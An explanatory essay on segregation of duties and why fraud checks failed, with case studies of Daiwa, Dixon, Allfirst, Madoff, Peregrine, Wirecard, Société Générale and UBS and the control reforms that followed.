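The Board drew five lessons for management, including that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system. It saw no need to fundamentally change the law or the structure of British supervision. Its other recommendations were about how supervisors worked. The Bank of England accepted all 17 that were addressed to it, which included learning more about the non-banking businesses of the groups it supervised, working more closely with other regulators, and regularly meeting the chairmen of major banks' audit committees to ask about control problems. Such meetings would have given the Bank a chance to hear about the August 1994 audit. The Board was less keen on American-style inspections on banks' premises, because it thought nobody had demonstrated their advantage.

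Opposition politicians found this too mild. In the Lords three days later, Lord Eatwell argued that the collapse had required a rogue trader, a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system, and that only the regulatory system was still in place (Hansard, 1995). The Bank reorganised its supervision the next year, after a nine-month review by the accountants Arthur Andersen.

Ten directors of Barings companies were banned from running any company. Three of them contested the case, and the judge, Jonathan Parker, disqualified them for between four and six years. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties* lists leaving Leeson in full control of both the front and back offices among the failures Parker found. His general rule was that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise it. He added that a director who does not understand a business cannot make informed decisions about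 it.

The Barings affair led banks to create middle offices between the traders and the books to watch traders more directly, according to the École de Paris du management, which notes that Société Générale had a middle office and suffered its own scandal anyway. Allfirst, an American bank, had a back office separate from its currency trader but still lost $691 million, because the trader supplied the evidence that the back office relied on.

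### Daiwa's New York branch

Seven months after Barings fell, the Japanese bank Daiwa disclosed that its New York branch had lost $1.1 billion over eleven years. The trader, Toshihide Iguchi, dealt in US government bonds. He had started in the branch's custody department, which held securities for the bank and its customers, and he kept control of custody when he became a trader in 1984.

Another bank, Bankers Trust, held the securities for Daiwa and sent it statements. Bankers Trust had no reason to lie, so the statements should have been good outside evidence, but they went to Iguchi's department. When he lost money on a trade, he sold bonds from the custody account to cover the loss and then produced a false statement that still listed them.

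Customers whose bonds Iguchi had sold still expected interest on them, and might ask to sell them. He paid these customers by selling other bonds, and falsified the records of those as well. By 1995 he had sold about $377 million of customers' securities and $733 million of the bank's own, which together account for the loss. Over the period he made some 30,000 unauthorised trades.

Leeson had to persuade London to meet the daily cash demands that his losses on the exchange produced, whereas Iguchi could raise the cash himself because he controlled the assets as well as the records. Nobody at Daiwa's head office in Osaka had to send him money or wonder why he wanted it. That probably explains much of why he went undetected for eleven years and Leeson for less than three, although a steadier market also helped.

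In 1993, Federal Reserve examiners criticised the branch for combining trading and custody. The branch assured them that it had separated the two, but the concealment went on for another two years. No check uncovered it before Iguchi confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president in July 1995, and the bank waited until 18 September to tell the Federal Reserve. In November the American authorities ordered Daiwa to close its operations in the United States within three months. The following February it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid a $340 million fine. The punishment was mostly for misleading examiners and for what the bank's managers did after they learned of the loss, rather than for the weak controls that allowed it.

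### Dixon, Illinois

The same pattern also occurs outside trading. From 1983, Rita Crundwell ran the finances of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people in northern Illinois, as its comptroller. Between December 1990 and her arrest in April 2012, she stole $53.7 million from the city, about $2.5 million a year, and spent much of it on breeding and showing horses.

In 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she used. Its initials, RSCDA, looked like those of a sewer or development fund. As comptroller she could move tax revenue between the city's real accounts, and she wrote cheques from one of those to the account she had opened. To support the payments, she made up invoices from the State of Illinois for public works and showed them to the city's auditors. When the mayor and the council asked why money was short, she said the state was late in paying Dixon its share of taxes.

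She could therefore authorise a payment, make it, record it and explain it. The invoices the auditors saw agreed with the ledger because she had produced both. The state's record of its payments would have contradicted hers, as would a list from the bank of every account in the city's name.

That list more or less describes how she was caught. In the autumn of 2011 she took a long leave, and the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, stood in for her. Swanson asked the bank for all of the city's statements and found one for an account she did not recognise. She took it to the mayor, who had never heard of the account either, and he called the FBI. Crundwell had been away before, but this time someone else was doing her job and got the statements directly from the bank. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

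Dixon was a small city run by part-time council members, and a second finance officer would have cost money every year. But the mayor could have opened the bank's letters himself instead, at no cost.

### How often weak controls appear in fraud cases

Three famous cases can show how a fraud works but not how common it is. The best-known attempt at a count comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, which surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. The 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories, with a median loss of $145,000. Investigators most often named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that let the fraud happen (32% of cases), followed by the overriding of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%).

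These figures have several limits:

- **They cover only detected frauds.** The survey cannot include a fraud that nobody found. Someone who controls the record of her own work is harder to detect, so the worst failures of separate hands may be under-represented. Iguchi would have been absent from any such survey in 1994 and Crundwell from any in 2010.
- **The investigators judged in hindsight.** Once a fraud has succeeded, almost any organisation looks as if it lacked controls. An investigator also has to choose one main weakness, although Barings would fit all three of the categories above.
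- **There is no comparison group.** If 32% of organisations without a fraud also lacked controls, the figure would tell us nothing about whether controls prevent fraud.
- **The categories are broad.** A lack of controls might mean one person doing two jobs, or it might mean an unlocked storeroom.

The distinction between missing and overridden controls is still useful. The investigators reported that in roughly one case in five, someone overrode an existing control that should have worked. A second clerk would have solved Dixon's problem, but does much less to stop a manager who can tell both clerks what to write.

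## Checkers who relied on evidence from the person they were checking

A second person in Dixon's finance office would have helped only if that person had received the bank's statements without Rita Crundwell handling them first. Many organisations appoint a second person but let the person being checked supply the paperwork. Allfirst had a back office, Bernard Madoff's firm had federal examiners, and the futures broker Peregrine had an outside auditor and a regulator. In each of these frauds, an outsider held a record that contradicted the wrongdoer, but the checkers either did not ask the outsider for it or asked in a way that let the wrongdoer answer.

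### False options at Allfirst

John Rusnak traded currencies in Baltimore for Allfirst, which belonged to Allied Irish Banks. After his losses came to light in February 2002, the banks' boards commissioned the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), often called the Ludwig report, from Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group. The investigators called their findings preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to talk to them. But they had the bank's records and interviewed about 55 present and former employees.

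Rusnak claimed to profit from small price differences between currency options and currency forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies on a later date at a rate fixed now, but he mostly bet that the yen would rise. When it fell in about 1997, he lost heavily and seems to have begun inventing options to cover the loss.

He typically entered two options at a time. Allfirst supposedly sold a bank in Tokyo or Singapore an option to sell yen at a price far above the market, and bought one from the same bank on the same terms except for the expiry date. The table uses an invented premium of $10 million.

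| | Option Allfirst "sold" | Option Allfirst "bought" |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Allfirst receives $10 million | Allfirst pays $10 million |
| Expiry | The same day | About a month later |
| Effect on the books that evening | Allfirst's obligation disappears | An asset of $10 million remains |

The two premiums cancelled out, so no cash moved. Allfirst's books contained an asset the bank had never paid for, which could hide $10 million of real losses. After a month, Rusnak replaced the option with another false pair.

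The pairs made no sense as trades. An option with a month to run should cost more than one that expires today, yet the premiums were equal. The bank in Tokyo had also repeatedly let very valuable options lapse. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day of sale, so nobody looked at them.

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade with the other party, and the supposed counterparties were branches of major international banks with their own records. At first Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers. From September 1998 he rarely did, because he had apparently persuaded the clerk who confirmed his trades not to confirm the pairs. He argued that they involved no net payment, and confirming them would have meant telephoning Asia in the middle of the night. The clerk said that senior colleagues had agreed to this at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators could not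 corroborate that with anyone he named, and the practice had begun before the meeting.

The argument about cash was backwards, because trades that move no cash need confirmation more than others do. A payment is harder to forge than a trade ticket, and Barings' best chance of catching Leeson was to check the money that London sent to Singapore. If a trade moves no cash, no bank has a record of a payment, and the counterparty's confirmation may be the only outside evidence that the trade exists. The trades Allfirst stopped confirming were therefore the ones for which it had no other evidence. Rusnak's real trades also left few payments to check, since most of them went through accounts at Bank of America and Citibank that settled once a month and required no collateral in between.

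Allfirst's internal auditors came close to finding a false option in August 2000, when they sampled 25 transactions to check whether the back office had confirmed them. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, though about half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. The investigators calculated that one more option in the sample would have raised the chance of picking a false one to about 75%, and four more to over 95%.

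Those percentages assume that the auditors would have recognised a false option once they had picked it. Two months earlier, the back office had asked about another of Rusnak's trades that lacked a confirmation. He produced one that gave the day of the question as the trade date, although he had booked the trade earlier, and the treasury's managers accepted it. He would probably have produced a missing document for the auditors too, so they had to ask the bank in Tokyo to be sure that an option was real.

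On 30 January 2002 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets with no confirmations attached, found twelve such trades in all, and told the clerk to call the banks in Asia that night. The banks he reached said they had no such options on their books or did not trade them. By the morning of 1 February, Rusnak had left twelve written confirmations on the clerk's desk. He had made them on his own computer, with counterfeit logos, and stored them in a file labelled "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and insisted on confirming by telephone. On Monday 4 February Rusnak did not come to work.

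Allfirst lost $691.2 million. The loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, so the same calls two years earlier would have saved it about $600 million.

### Exchange rates from the trader's own computer

Allfirst also needed exchange rates to value Rusnak's positions, and its policy required prices from a source independent of the traders. Staff used to print the daily rates from Reuters, the market data service, and check them by hand. In 2000 an analyst in the middle office proposed loading them automatically. Rusnak said he needed the rates too, to keep within his risk limit, and suggested a feed from one of his own files. The analyst agreed, and the rates then went from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his computer's hard disk, and from there to a database that all three offices used.

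A small change to a rate could hide a large loss. Suppose Rusnak had agreed to buy 12 billion yen in three months' time at 120 yen to the dollar, a purchase worth $100 million. If the market rate for that date moved to 122, the yen would be worth only $98.4 million and he would have lost about $1.6 million. If the database contained 120.2 instead, the loss would appear to be about $166,000, which is within the $200,000 monthly limit his manager had set. According to the investigators, he distorted his results mostly through false "forward points", the adjustments that turn today's exchange rate into a rate for later delivery.

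In July 2000 an analyst from a separate risk assessment group learned that the back office relied on Rusnak for its currency rates, and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". She asked why the back office did not get the rates itself, and was told that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a Reuters feed. The following spring she and her successor asked Rusnak to email them the spreadsheet. They saw at once that the cells for yen and euros, the currencies he traded most, took their rates from his computer by a route that bypassed Reuters. The back office did not start using its own download until October 2001.

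Nobody then went back to check whether Rusnak had used the loophole. The internal auditors were reassured because his rates at the time of the repair matched an independent source. But he had stopped altering them in about April, around the time the analysts asked him for the file. Their request had warned him to clean it up, and only comparing his old rates with Reuters' old rates could have shown what he had been doing.

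Rusnak had similar influence over value at risk, the bank's main measure of how much he might lose. The bank's model generated 1,000 possible sets of market rates and used the tenth-worst result. The employee who ran it was supposed to be checking Rusnak independently, but her spreadsheet took some of its figures from his computer, including trades that he claimed to have made late in the day. These "holdover" trades made his position look smaller, and he used them on 52 of 58 days that experts from Allied Irish Banks later sampled. Checking the next day's trading records would have shown that the trades did not exist.

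A $10,000 feed would have given Allfirst true rates and shown when Rusnak broke his loss limit. It would not have exposed the false options, because applying a correct rate to an invented trade still gives a false value. The investigators therefore recommended that risk staff verify prices directly with a market source and that the back office immediately confirm all trades, whether or not cash moved. They also wanted the bank to ask every counterparty once a year to list all its open trades with the bank, which could reveal trades missing from Allfirst's books. By the end of 2001, Allfirst owed $380.8 million on real options that Rusnak had sold to raise cash and then removed from the books by recording false repurchases.

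### Madoff and the depository

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known New York brokerage and, less visibly, managed money for private clients and investment funds. His firm claimed to buy shares and options for these clients and to hold the shares itself, and it sent out the statements that listed them. No separate company had to confirm that the purchases had taken place or that the shares existed. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. He confessed in December 2008 and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

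The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of the securities that American banks and brokers hold, could have contradicted the statements. It lists each member's total holdings but not those of the member's clients, so a client could not look up his own shares there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, could have asked the DTC for the member's total.

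H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, investigated why the agency had not uncovered Bernard Madoff's fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his business, but had never verified his trading through an independent third party.

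In 1992 the SEC suspected an associate of Madoff's of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that the associate had placed all his customers' money with Madoff. Examiners looked at DTC records, but they got them from Madoff. Kotz thought there was "an excellent chance" that records from DTC itself would have exposed the fraud sixteen years before it collapsed. The SEC made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, apparently without considering that Madoff might have taken it from other clients.

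In 2004, after a hedge fund manager complained about Madoff, examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body, for trading data. They never sent it, on the grounds that reviewing the data would take too long. Another team unknowingly opened an almost identical examination and learned of the first one from Madoff. In a later investigation, enforcement staff drafted a letter to the European firms that supposedly traded options with him, but did not send it.

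When Madoff testified in May 2006, he gave SEC investigators his DTC account number. He later told the Inspector General's office that he had thought, "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over" (ABA Journal, *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*). He was "astonished" when nobody followed up, according to Insurance Journal (2009).

Accounts of the Inspector General's findings suggest a wide gap between what Madoff claimed to hold and what he actually held. CounterPunch's *Bernie Madoff and the Watchdog That Didn't Bite* (2010) reports that the DTC account contained only $18 million. Daily Kos, a political blog, reports that a single client fund supposedly held $2.5 billion through him. Neither outlet is an ideal source for these figures, but a gap a tenth as large would still have been obvious.

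A request to DTC would have had to cover the right date, because Madoff's strategy supposedly moved clients out of shares and into cash when the market was about to fall, and an empty account on the wrong day would have proved nothing. The consultants who repeated parts of the examinations for the Inspector General therefore chose dates in January and March 2005 and compared the shares on client funds' statements with DTC's records for those dates. SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) concluded that such an analysis, with further inquiry, would probably have led to the Ponzi scheme or at least to the fictitious trades. The consultants knew the answer before they started, which makes any test look easier, but the examiners did not have to come up with the suspicion themselves. The hedge fund manager had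 already questioned whether Madoff traded options in the volume he claimed. The second examination arose from another firm's internal emails, in which the examiners who found them saw "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the SEC's staff. He described inexperienced teams who looked mainly for front-running, trading ahead of a client's order to profit from its effect on the price. An examiner looking for front-running assumes the orders are real and studies their timing, so the firm's own records seem a reasonable place to start. One team also believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that invested with Madoff. Two complaints had questioned the independence of Madoff's auditor, but neither team looked into that.

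A senior SEC examiner told Kotz that the firm's own records were useless for this purpose because people who are stealing money are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records".

Some private investors did better than the SEC, although they could not demand documents. They compared the volume of options Madoff claimed to trade with the volume on the exchanges, noticed that no firm seemed to be on the other side of his trades, and stayed away. Madoff reassured other, hesitant clients by telling them, truthfully, that the SEC had examined him, but those examinations had relied on his own records.

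### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker run from Cedar Falls, Iowa, held its customers' money in an account at U.S. Bank. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, stole from that account and forged the bank's statements to match the books. He gave the forgeries to his accounting staff, who knew nothing of the theft and found no discrepancies when they reconciled the books with the statements.

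The National Futures Association (NFA), the American futures industry's self-regulatory body, wrote to the bank to confirm the balance shown on the statements. But according to farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois, regulators had concluded from the statements that the bank's address was PO Box 706, which belonged to Wasendorf. He collected their letters, forged the bank's replies and sent them back.

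The same trick also deceived the outside auditor. CFTC (2013), an announcement by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how Peregrine's staff gave her the confirmation request and an envelope for it. She posted the request herself, as an auditor should, but it went to the post office box that Wasendorf controlled. The commission permanently barred her from practising before it as an accountant.

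The regulator and the auditor both needed the bank's own figure for the balance, and both thought they had obtained it. But they had written to the address on the statement they were checking. A forged statement can carry a forged address, so a letter sent there can't verify the balance. An accountant makes the same mistake by calling the phone number printed on a doubtful invoice. The regulator and the auditor could have found the bank's real address in any directory.

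The NFA eventually asked Peregrine to use Confirmation.com, an electronic service that sends an auditor's question to the bank and returns the answer without passing it through the customer. Wasendorf had to authorise this, and he refused for months. According to Fox (2012), a presentation by the service's founder, he relented on Sunday 8 July 2012, and within 24 hours the NFA learned that an account with a reported balance of about $220 million at the end of 2011 had held about $6 million. Fox had a product to sell, but the dates are consistent with other reports. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July, and the firm collapsed the next day.

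Wasendorf left a signed confession in his car. He wrote in it that the forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*. The regulator had perhaps dozens of opportunities to check the balance in that time, but they all relied on evidence from him, just as the accountant's monthly checks relied on forged delivery notes. The first check through another channel exposed the fraud. His long refusal to authorise the service was a warning, because an honest broker loses nothing when its bank confirms a balance.

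### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in accounts that a trustee held for it, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The *Financial Times* reported that month that from 2016 to 2018 the auditor, EY, had not asked the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Wirecard had chosen the trustee and supplied his name, so he was not an independent source, although the auditors may have thought his word was as good as a bank's. A statement from the bank itself would have settled the matter. When EY pressed two Philippine banks for one in 2020, they answered that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. EY blamed an elaborate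 fraud by several parties around the world, but forged documents could not change the banks' own records.

### Custody after Madoff

The SEC's examiners accepted all 37 of the Inspector General's recommendations. One required them to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party, and another gave staff direct access to the databases of bodies such as FINRA, the NASD's successor.

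At the end of 2009 the SEC also changed its custody rule, which applies to investment advisers who hold clients' assets or can withdraw them. Previously an adviser could send clients its own account statements if an accountant made a surprise visit once a year. Now the adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian, usually a bank or a broker, sends statements straight to the clients at least every quarter. Most advisers with custody also need the annual surprise visit, and the accountant must tell the SEC about any serious discrepancy within one business day of finding it.

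The SEC continued to let advisers act as custodians of their clients' assets, as Madoff had done. Many large financial groups do this honestly, and a ban would have forced them to move their clients' assets elsewhere. An adviser that uses its own firm or a related one as custodian must hire an accountant subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of auditors. Each year the accountant reports on the custodian's controls and checks that its records agree with those of an independent holder such as DTC.

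This would have made Madoff's fraud much harder, but the adviser still supplies the client list that the accountant compares with DTC's records. Suppose an adviser owes 100 clients $1 million each and has only $20 million in securities at DTC. He gives the accountant a list of 20 clients. DTC confirms the $20 million, the 20 clients confirm their accounts, and everything matches. The other 80 keep receiving statements that he prints himself. DTC cannot identify the missing clients because it never had their names. The accountant would have to find them some other way, such as by tracing deposits in the adviser's bank account back to the people who sent them.

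The rule also has exceptions. An adviser whose only power over clients' money is to deduct its fees does not need a surprise visit. An adviser to a private fund can usually avoid one by sending investors audited accounts, but the value of those accounts depends on where the auditor gets the evidence. If the auditor asks a dishonest custodian for a list of the fund's holdings, the custodian will confirm its own false statement.

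### Direct confirmation after Peregrine

After Peregrine, the NFA and CME Group moved from occasional letters to daily reports. Banks that hold customers' money for futures brokers send in the balances electronically, and a computer compares them with what each broker has reported. Wasendorf's method no longer works because there is no letter to intercept. Daily reporting also leaves much less room for Leeson's trick of backdating a payment to a reporting date.

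However, a bank can confirm a broker's balance without knowing how much the broker owes its customers. Suppose a broker owes customers $200 million, has stolen $50 million and reports owing them only $150 million. The bank truthfully confirms a balance of $150 million, and the computer finds no difference. To catch this, a regulator has to ask each customer what balance the broker's statement shows and add up the answers. As with the adviser's clients, the regulator first needs a complete list of customers that did not come from the broker.

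Electronic confirmation also depends on how the service registers banks. If customers can nominate the person who answers for their bank, a dishonest one could supply an email address it controls, as Wasendorf did with a post office box. A careful service verifies each bank independently before passing on questions, and the auditor relies on that work. She also has to notice when a company keeps its money somewhere the service does not reach. Eight years after Confirmation.com exposed Peregrine in a day, for example, Wirecard's supposed accounts were with a trustee on another continent.

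## Checkers who saw a mismatch and did not act on it

The examiners who visited Madoff relied mainly on records that he supplied. At Société Générale, a French bank, control staff noticed anomalies in the records of a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, dozens of times between June 2006 and January 2008. They usually asked him about the anomalies, and he gave an explanation or cancelled the trade. UBS, a Swiss bank, studied his case to avoid repeating it, but lost $2.3 billion in a similar way in 2011. Each bank separated its front, middle and back offices and had evidence that its trader did not control, but nobody pursued that evidence far enough.

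### Kerviel's false trades

Kerviel worked in the bank's middle office from 2000 to 2005, according to *Back-office savvy aided SG fraud* (Sawyer and Campbell, 2008). As a trader he dealt in turbo warrants, options that lapse if a share or an index reaches a set level. He quoted prices to customers and had to hedge what he sold so that the bank kept little risk. His desk's limit for net market risk was €125 million. By 18 January 2008 he had bought €49 billion of share-index futures, nearly 400 times that limit.

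Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, explains how Kerviel hid his positions. The limit applied to the net position, so he entered false sales to match his real purchases, and the risk system showed almost no net position. Anyone who asked the supposed buyer about a false sale would have exposed it, so he chose kinds of trade for which nobody would ask for days or weeks.

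| Kind of false trade | Why nobody checked it at once | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty left blank or marked "pending" | The trade appeared in the front office's system but not in the accounts | A comparison of the front- and back-office systems |
| Trade with Click Options, a subsidiary of the bank | The bank did not confirm trades within the group | A monthly reconciliation between the two companies |
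| Start date well in the future | Banks confirm such trades only a few days before they start | Confirmation about five days before the start date |

He cancelled the trade and entered another before a check was due, or when someone asked. The inspectors counted 947 false trades of this sort. The counterparty was blank in 358 of them, "pending" in 331 and Click Options in 199. A few of the blanks may have been honest mistakes.

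Kerviel also had to hide his results. By the end of 2007 he had made about €1.5 billion, far more than his job could explain. He entered false purchases and sales of the same shares at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the company Solarworld at €63 and selling them at €53, which created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million. He also entered "provisions", which were corrections meant for small errors in the bank's valuation models. The bank checked provisions only at the end of each month, and he usually removed his before then.

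The back office was organised by product. Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, told Sawyer in *SG moves on from Kerviel* that whenever staff queried a trade, Kerviel agreed to cancel it and then put it into a product that other staff checked. Each team saw a problem that he had promptly fixed.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors found 74 emails in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 related directly to the fraud, 25 related to it indirectly and 10 had no established link.

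Accounting staff who compared the bank's books with those of Click Options found gaps of €7 million in January 2007, €7 million in April, €242 million in May, €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June, and €0.8 billion in July. Each time they asked the operations division for the reason, as the procedure required, and learned that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. They did not tell their superiors about any of the gaps, including the one of €1.1 billion.

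Operations staff noticed that one of Kerviel's trades matured on a Saturday, and that another had a face value of €7 billion and a placeholder instead of a named counterparty. The market risk department raised 25 alerts and put them down to recurring faults in recording trades. It told Kerviel and his managers that he had exceeded a limit, and made sure the figure returned to normal.

According to Société Générale, control staff rarely broke the procedures. Its inspectors listed three cases, one in operations and two in a front-office support team. Elsewhere, staff did the required work, but the procedures did not require them to test Kerviel's answers. He forged seven emails to support those answers. The inspectors later found none of them in the bank's email archive, so the bank held the evidence that they were false.

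Telling a manager did not always help. In April and May 2007 the middle office warned two of Kerviel's superiors that his explanations for accounting differences did not make sense, and neither acted. Kerviel's direct manager had resigned in January, and nobody replaced him for two and a half months. In March Kerviel himself approved the monthly result of his main trading book. The new manager had no trading experience and did not consult the database of each day's trades. The inspectors thought it would have shown him the fraud.

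In November 2007 the German futures exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank. Among other things, it asked about purchases of 6,000 futures on the DAX, the main German share index, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department sent Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, and the manager saw nothing surprising in them.

The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in finding that Kerviel's managers were careless rather than complicit. Kerviel always insisted that they knew. Mediapart, a French news site, describes a report that cast doubt on his direct superior's account because there had been so many alerts. The accountants at PwC (2008), whom the bank's directors asked for a second opinion, started from the inspectors' findings and did not formally review them. If Kerviel's managers did know, the alerts that reached them went unheeded because of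 complicity rather than inattention. But most of the alerts never reached them, and the clerks' emails show what happened to the rest.

### Twelve days in January

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was using eight false forwards with Click Options to hide his profit. On 2 January 2008 he began getting the counterparty changed to an outside broker, and he sent the middle office a forged document to support the change. A clerk noticed that the document and the entry did not match on which side was buying. Kerviel resolved the discrepancy by telephone and email.

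On 7 January the risk department's daily report showed an enormous exposure to the broker, and staff suspected an error. The next day a member of the front-office support team asked Kerviel about it. He answered with jargon about late paperwork and said, "I owe money to the counterparty". She later admitted she had not understood him. On 9 January a colleague asked him to fix the problem, and that evening he cancelled all eight forwards, which he replaced with a provision of €1.49 billion. The warning disappeared from the report, and the risk department closed the case.

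The case came up again because the accountants who calculated the bank's capital were using a file dated 8 January, which still contained the trades. The eight forwards added about €3 billion to the assets against which the bank had to hold capital. On 15 January the accountants started asking questions. One wrote to operations the next day that the amounts were huge, and operations replied that all was well from its point of view. The accountant later described his message as "an excess of zealousness" because the middle office had already verified the documents, but those documents were forged.

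At a meeting on 17 January Kerviel learned that the exposure looked so large because the broker had no agreement to post collateral. He then said that the real counterparty was a different bank, and the next day he produced a forged email from that bank. A front-office employee who could not follow the explanation went to Kerviel's desk and kept asking about it, and that evening managers decided to telephone the bank. On Saturday 19 January the bank denied the trades. Sawyer and Campbell identify Deutsche Bank as one of the banks that Société Générale called.

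The call came twelve days after the first warning on 8 January. Kerviel built the €49 billion position between 2 and 18 January, so it would probably have been much smaller if the call had been made on the day of the warning. Closing the position lost €6.4 billion, which his earlier profit reduced to a net loss of €4.9 billion.

Kerviel had usually responded to queries by cancelling the trades. This worked for the daily risk report, which used current data, but it could not change a file the accountants already had. The accountants also needed a figure for the bank's capital that they could defend, and a cancellation did not explain what the trades had been. Once several teams were asking about the same eight trades, he could no longer satisfy each team separately.

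### UBS and the helpful back office

Kweku Adoboli traded on the London desk of UBS that dealt in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like those of a company. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator, fined the bank £29.7 million in its *Final Notice* (2012), which draws on an independent investigation of the events between June and September 2011. A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. He received a seven-year sentence.

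Adoboli's real positions were mostly in index futures. He concealed them in several ways:

- **One-sided internal futures.** When one desk of a bank buys from another, the books should show a purchase at the first and a sale at the second. The risk system at UBS let a trader name the counterparty simply as "internal", and it did not create the other half of the trade. Adoboli could therefore record a sale to nobody.
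- **Late booking.** He entered genuine futures in the settlement system but delayed entering them in the front office's risk system, so he could manipulate the profit it showed.
- **False ETF trades.** Some of these had settlement dates far enough ahead to postpone the moment when the absence of a counterparty would show. Others had prices away from the market, which the system did not filter out.

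The reconciliations found some of the mismatches. One of the one-sided trades appeared on a daily exception list from mid-July until August. A junior member of the operations division accepted Adoboli's explanation, and the item was cleared in August without further inquiry. On 19 August staff told Adoboli's supervisor about mismatches on internal futures. Adoboli said that he was building a position for an ETF provider, had been too busy to enter the new ETF trades, and had used internal futures in their place. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but did not find out whether his explanation was true.

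Product control, the part of the finance division that checked profit and loss, could leave an item out of the daily result while somebody corrected a booking error. During August, Adoboli asked for $1.6 billion of such suspensions, although his whole desk had earned $52 million in the second quarter. A junior controller neither challenged the requests adequately nor told a superior.

Month-end checks on the July balance sheet also found an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs on Adoboli's desk. The issue went through operations, product control and senior managers to a risk committee, which concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the difference himself on 31 August, and operations confirmed the next day that the position was flat. The bank discovered the fraud two weeks later.

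Operations staff saw their job as what the FSA calls "facilitation". They worked with the traders to clear mismatches quickly, relying on what the traders told them. Junior staff knew that the ETF desk produced many mismatches, so another one seemed normal, although the desk's history of untidy records could have been a reason to look harder.

The bank had also bought a computer system to send supervisors reports of cancelled, altered and late trades. After the desk moved to a new division in April 2011, the reports on ETF trades still went to its former supervisor. The reports on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the desk's traders.

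### Processing, workload and authority

Staff at both banks saw a mismatch and did not act on it. The reports support three explanations, which call for different remedies.

PwC found that staff at Société Générale confused resolving a discrepancy with checking the explanation for it. If a clerk's job is to reduce the number of open discrepancies, a trader who cancels a false trade helps her as much as one who proves that a trade is real. At UBS, much of what operations reported to managers measured efficiency, and the system did not look for patterns by trader.

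A check this narrow can also miss a problem when the figures agree. Between 1 and 18 January 2008, Société Générale's futures back office paid more than €500 million in extra cash deposits on five occasions, compared with once in all of 2007. The office checked the sum demanded by the clearing broker against the sum in the bank's own accounts, and the two matched because Kerviel's futures were real. Nobody was responsible for asking why the sums had grown.

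**Too few staff for the volume.** Trading volumes in Kerviel's division doubled in a year, and its front office grew from 4 people to 23 in two years. The middle office was short of staff throughout 2007 after many people had left. But checking all 39 alerts that related directly to the fraud would have taken only about 20 hours over a year and a half, at half an hour for each telephone call.

That calculation is unfair to the clerks, who did not know which 39 to choose. Mustier said the equity derivatives business did a few hundred thousand trades a day and might cancel thousands of them. He also said that staff with too many alerts would check none thoroughly. After the fraud, the inspectors examined 315 other employees whose trades or behaviour resembled Kerviel's in some respect and concluded that none had used his methods, which suggests that most warning signs are innocent.

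But size would have separated many of Kerviel's entries from the innocent ones. Provisions were usually tens or hundreds of thousands of euros and rarely more than a million. The inspectors listed nine of his, the smallest of which was €63 million. A rule requiring evidence from outside the front office for anything above €50 million would have caught all nine. He would no doubt have adapted, but he would have needed at least 30 entries to hide €1.49 billion below that threshold. A staff shortage is a poor explanation for leaving the biggest items alone, even if it can explain why nobody checked everything.

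The evidence that checkers lacked the authority to stop a trade is indirect, since neither the Société Générale report nor the UBS report describes a clerk who tried to block one and was overruled. PwC thought the middle and back offices at Société Générale lacked seniority and had not developed the critical attitude their work needed. At UBS, some middle-office staff hoped for jobs on the trading side, and the investigators thought this might have affected their behavior. Nobody disciplined Adoboli's desk when it exceeded its risk limit four times in three weeks. On one of those days, the supervisor congratulated the desk on its profit while reminding it to ask permission.

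Product control at UBS had the formal authority to refuse a suspension, but a junior controller may hesitate to use it against a trader whose desk is making record profits.

I think how the task was defined mattered most. Extra staff with the same instructions would have cleared Kerviel's differences faster, and a clerk with the power to block a trade has no reason to use it once the difference has disappeared. But the causes reinforce one another, because an overworked team has a strong incentive to treat an item as finished when it drops off the list.

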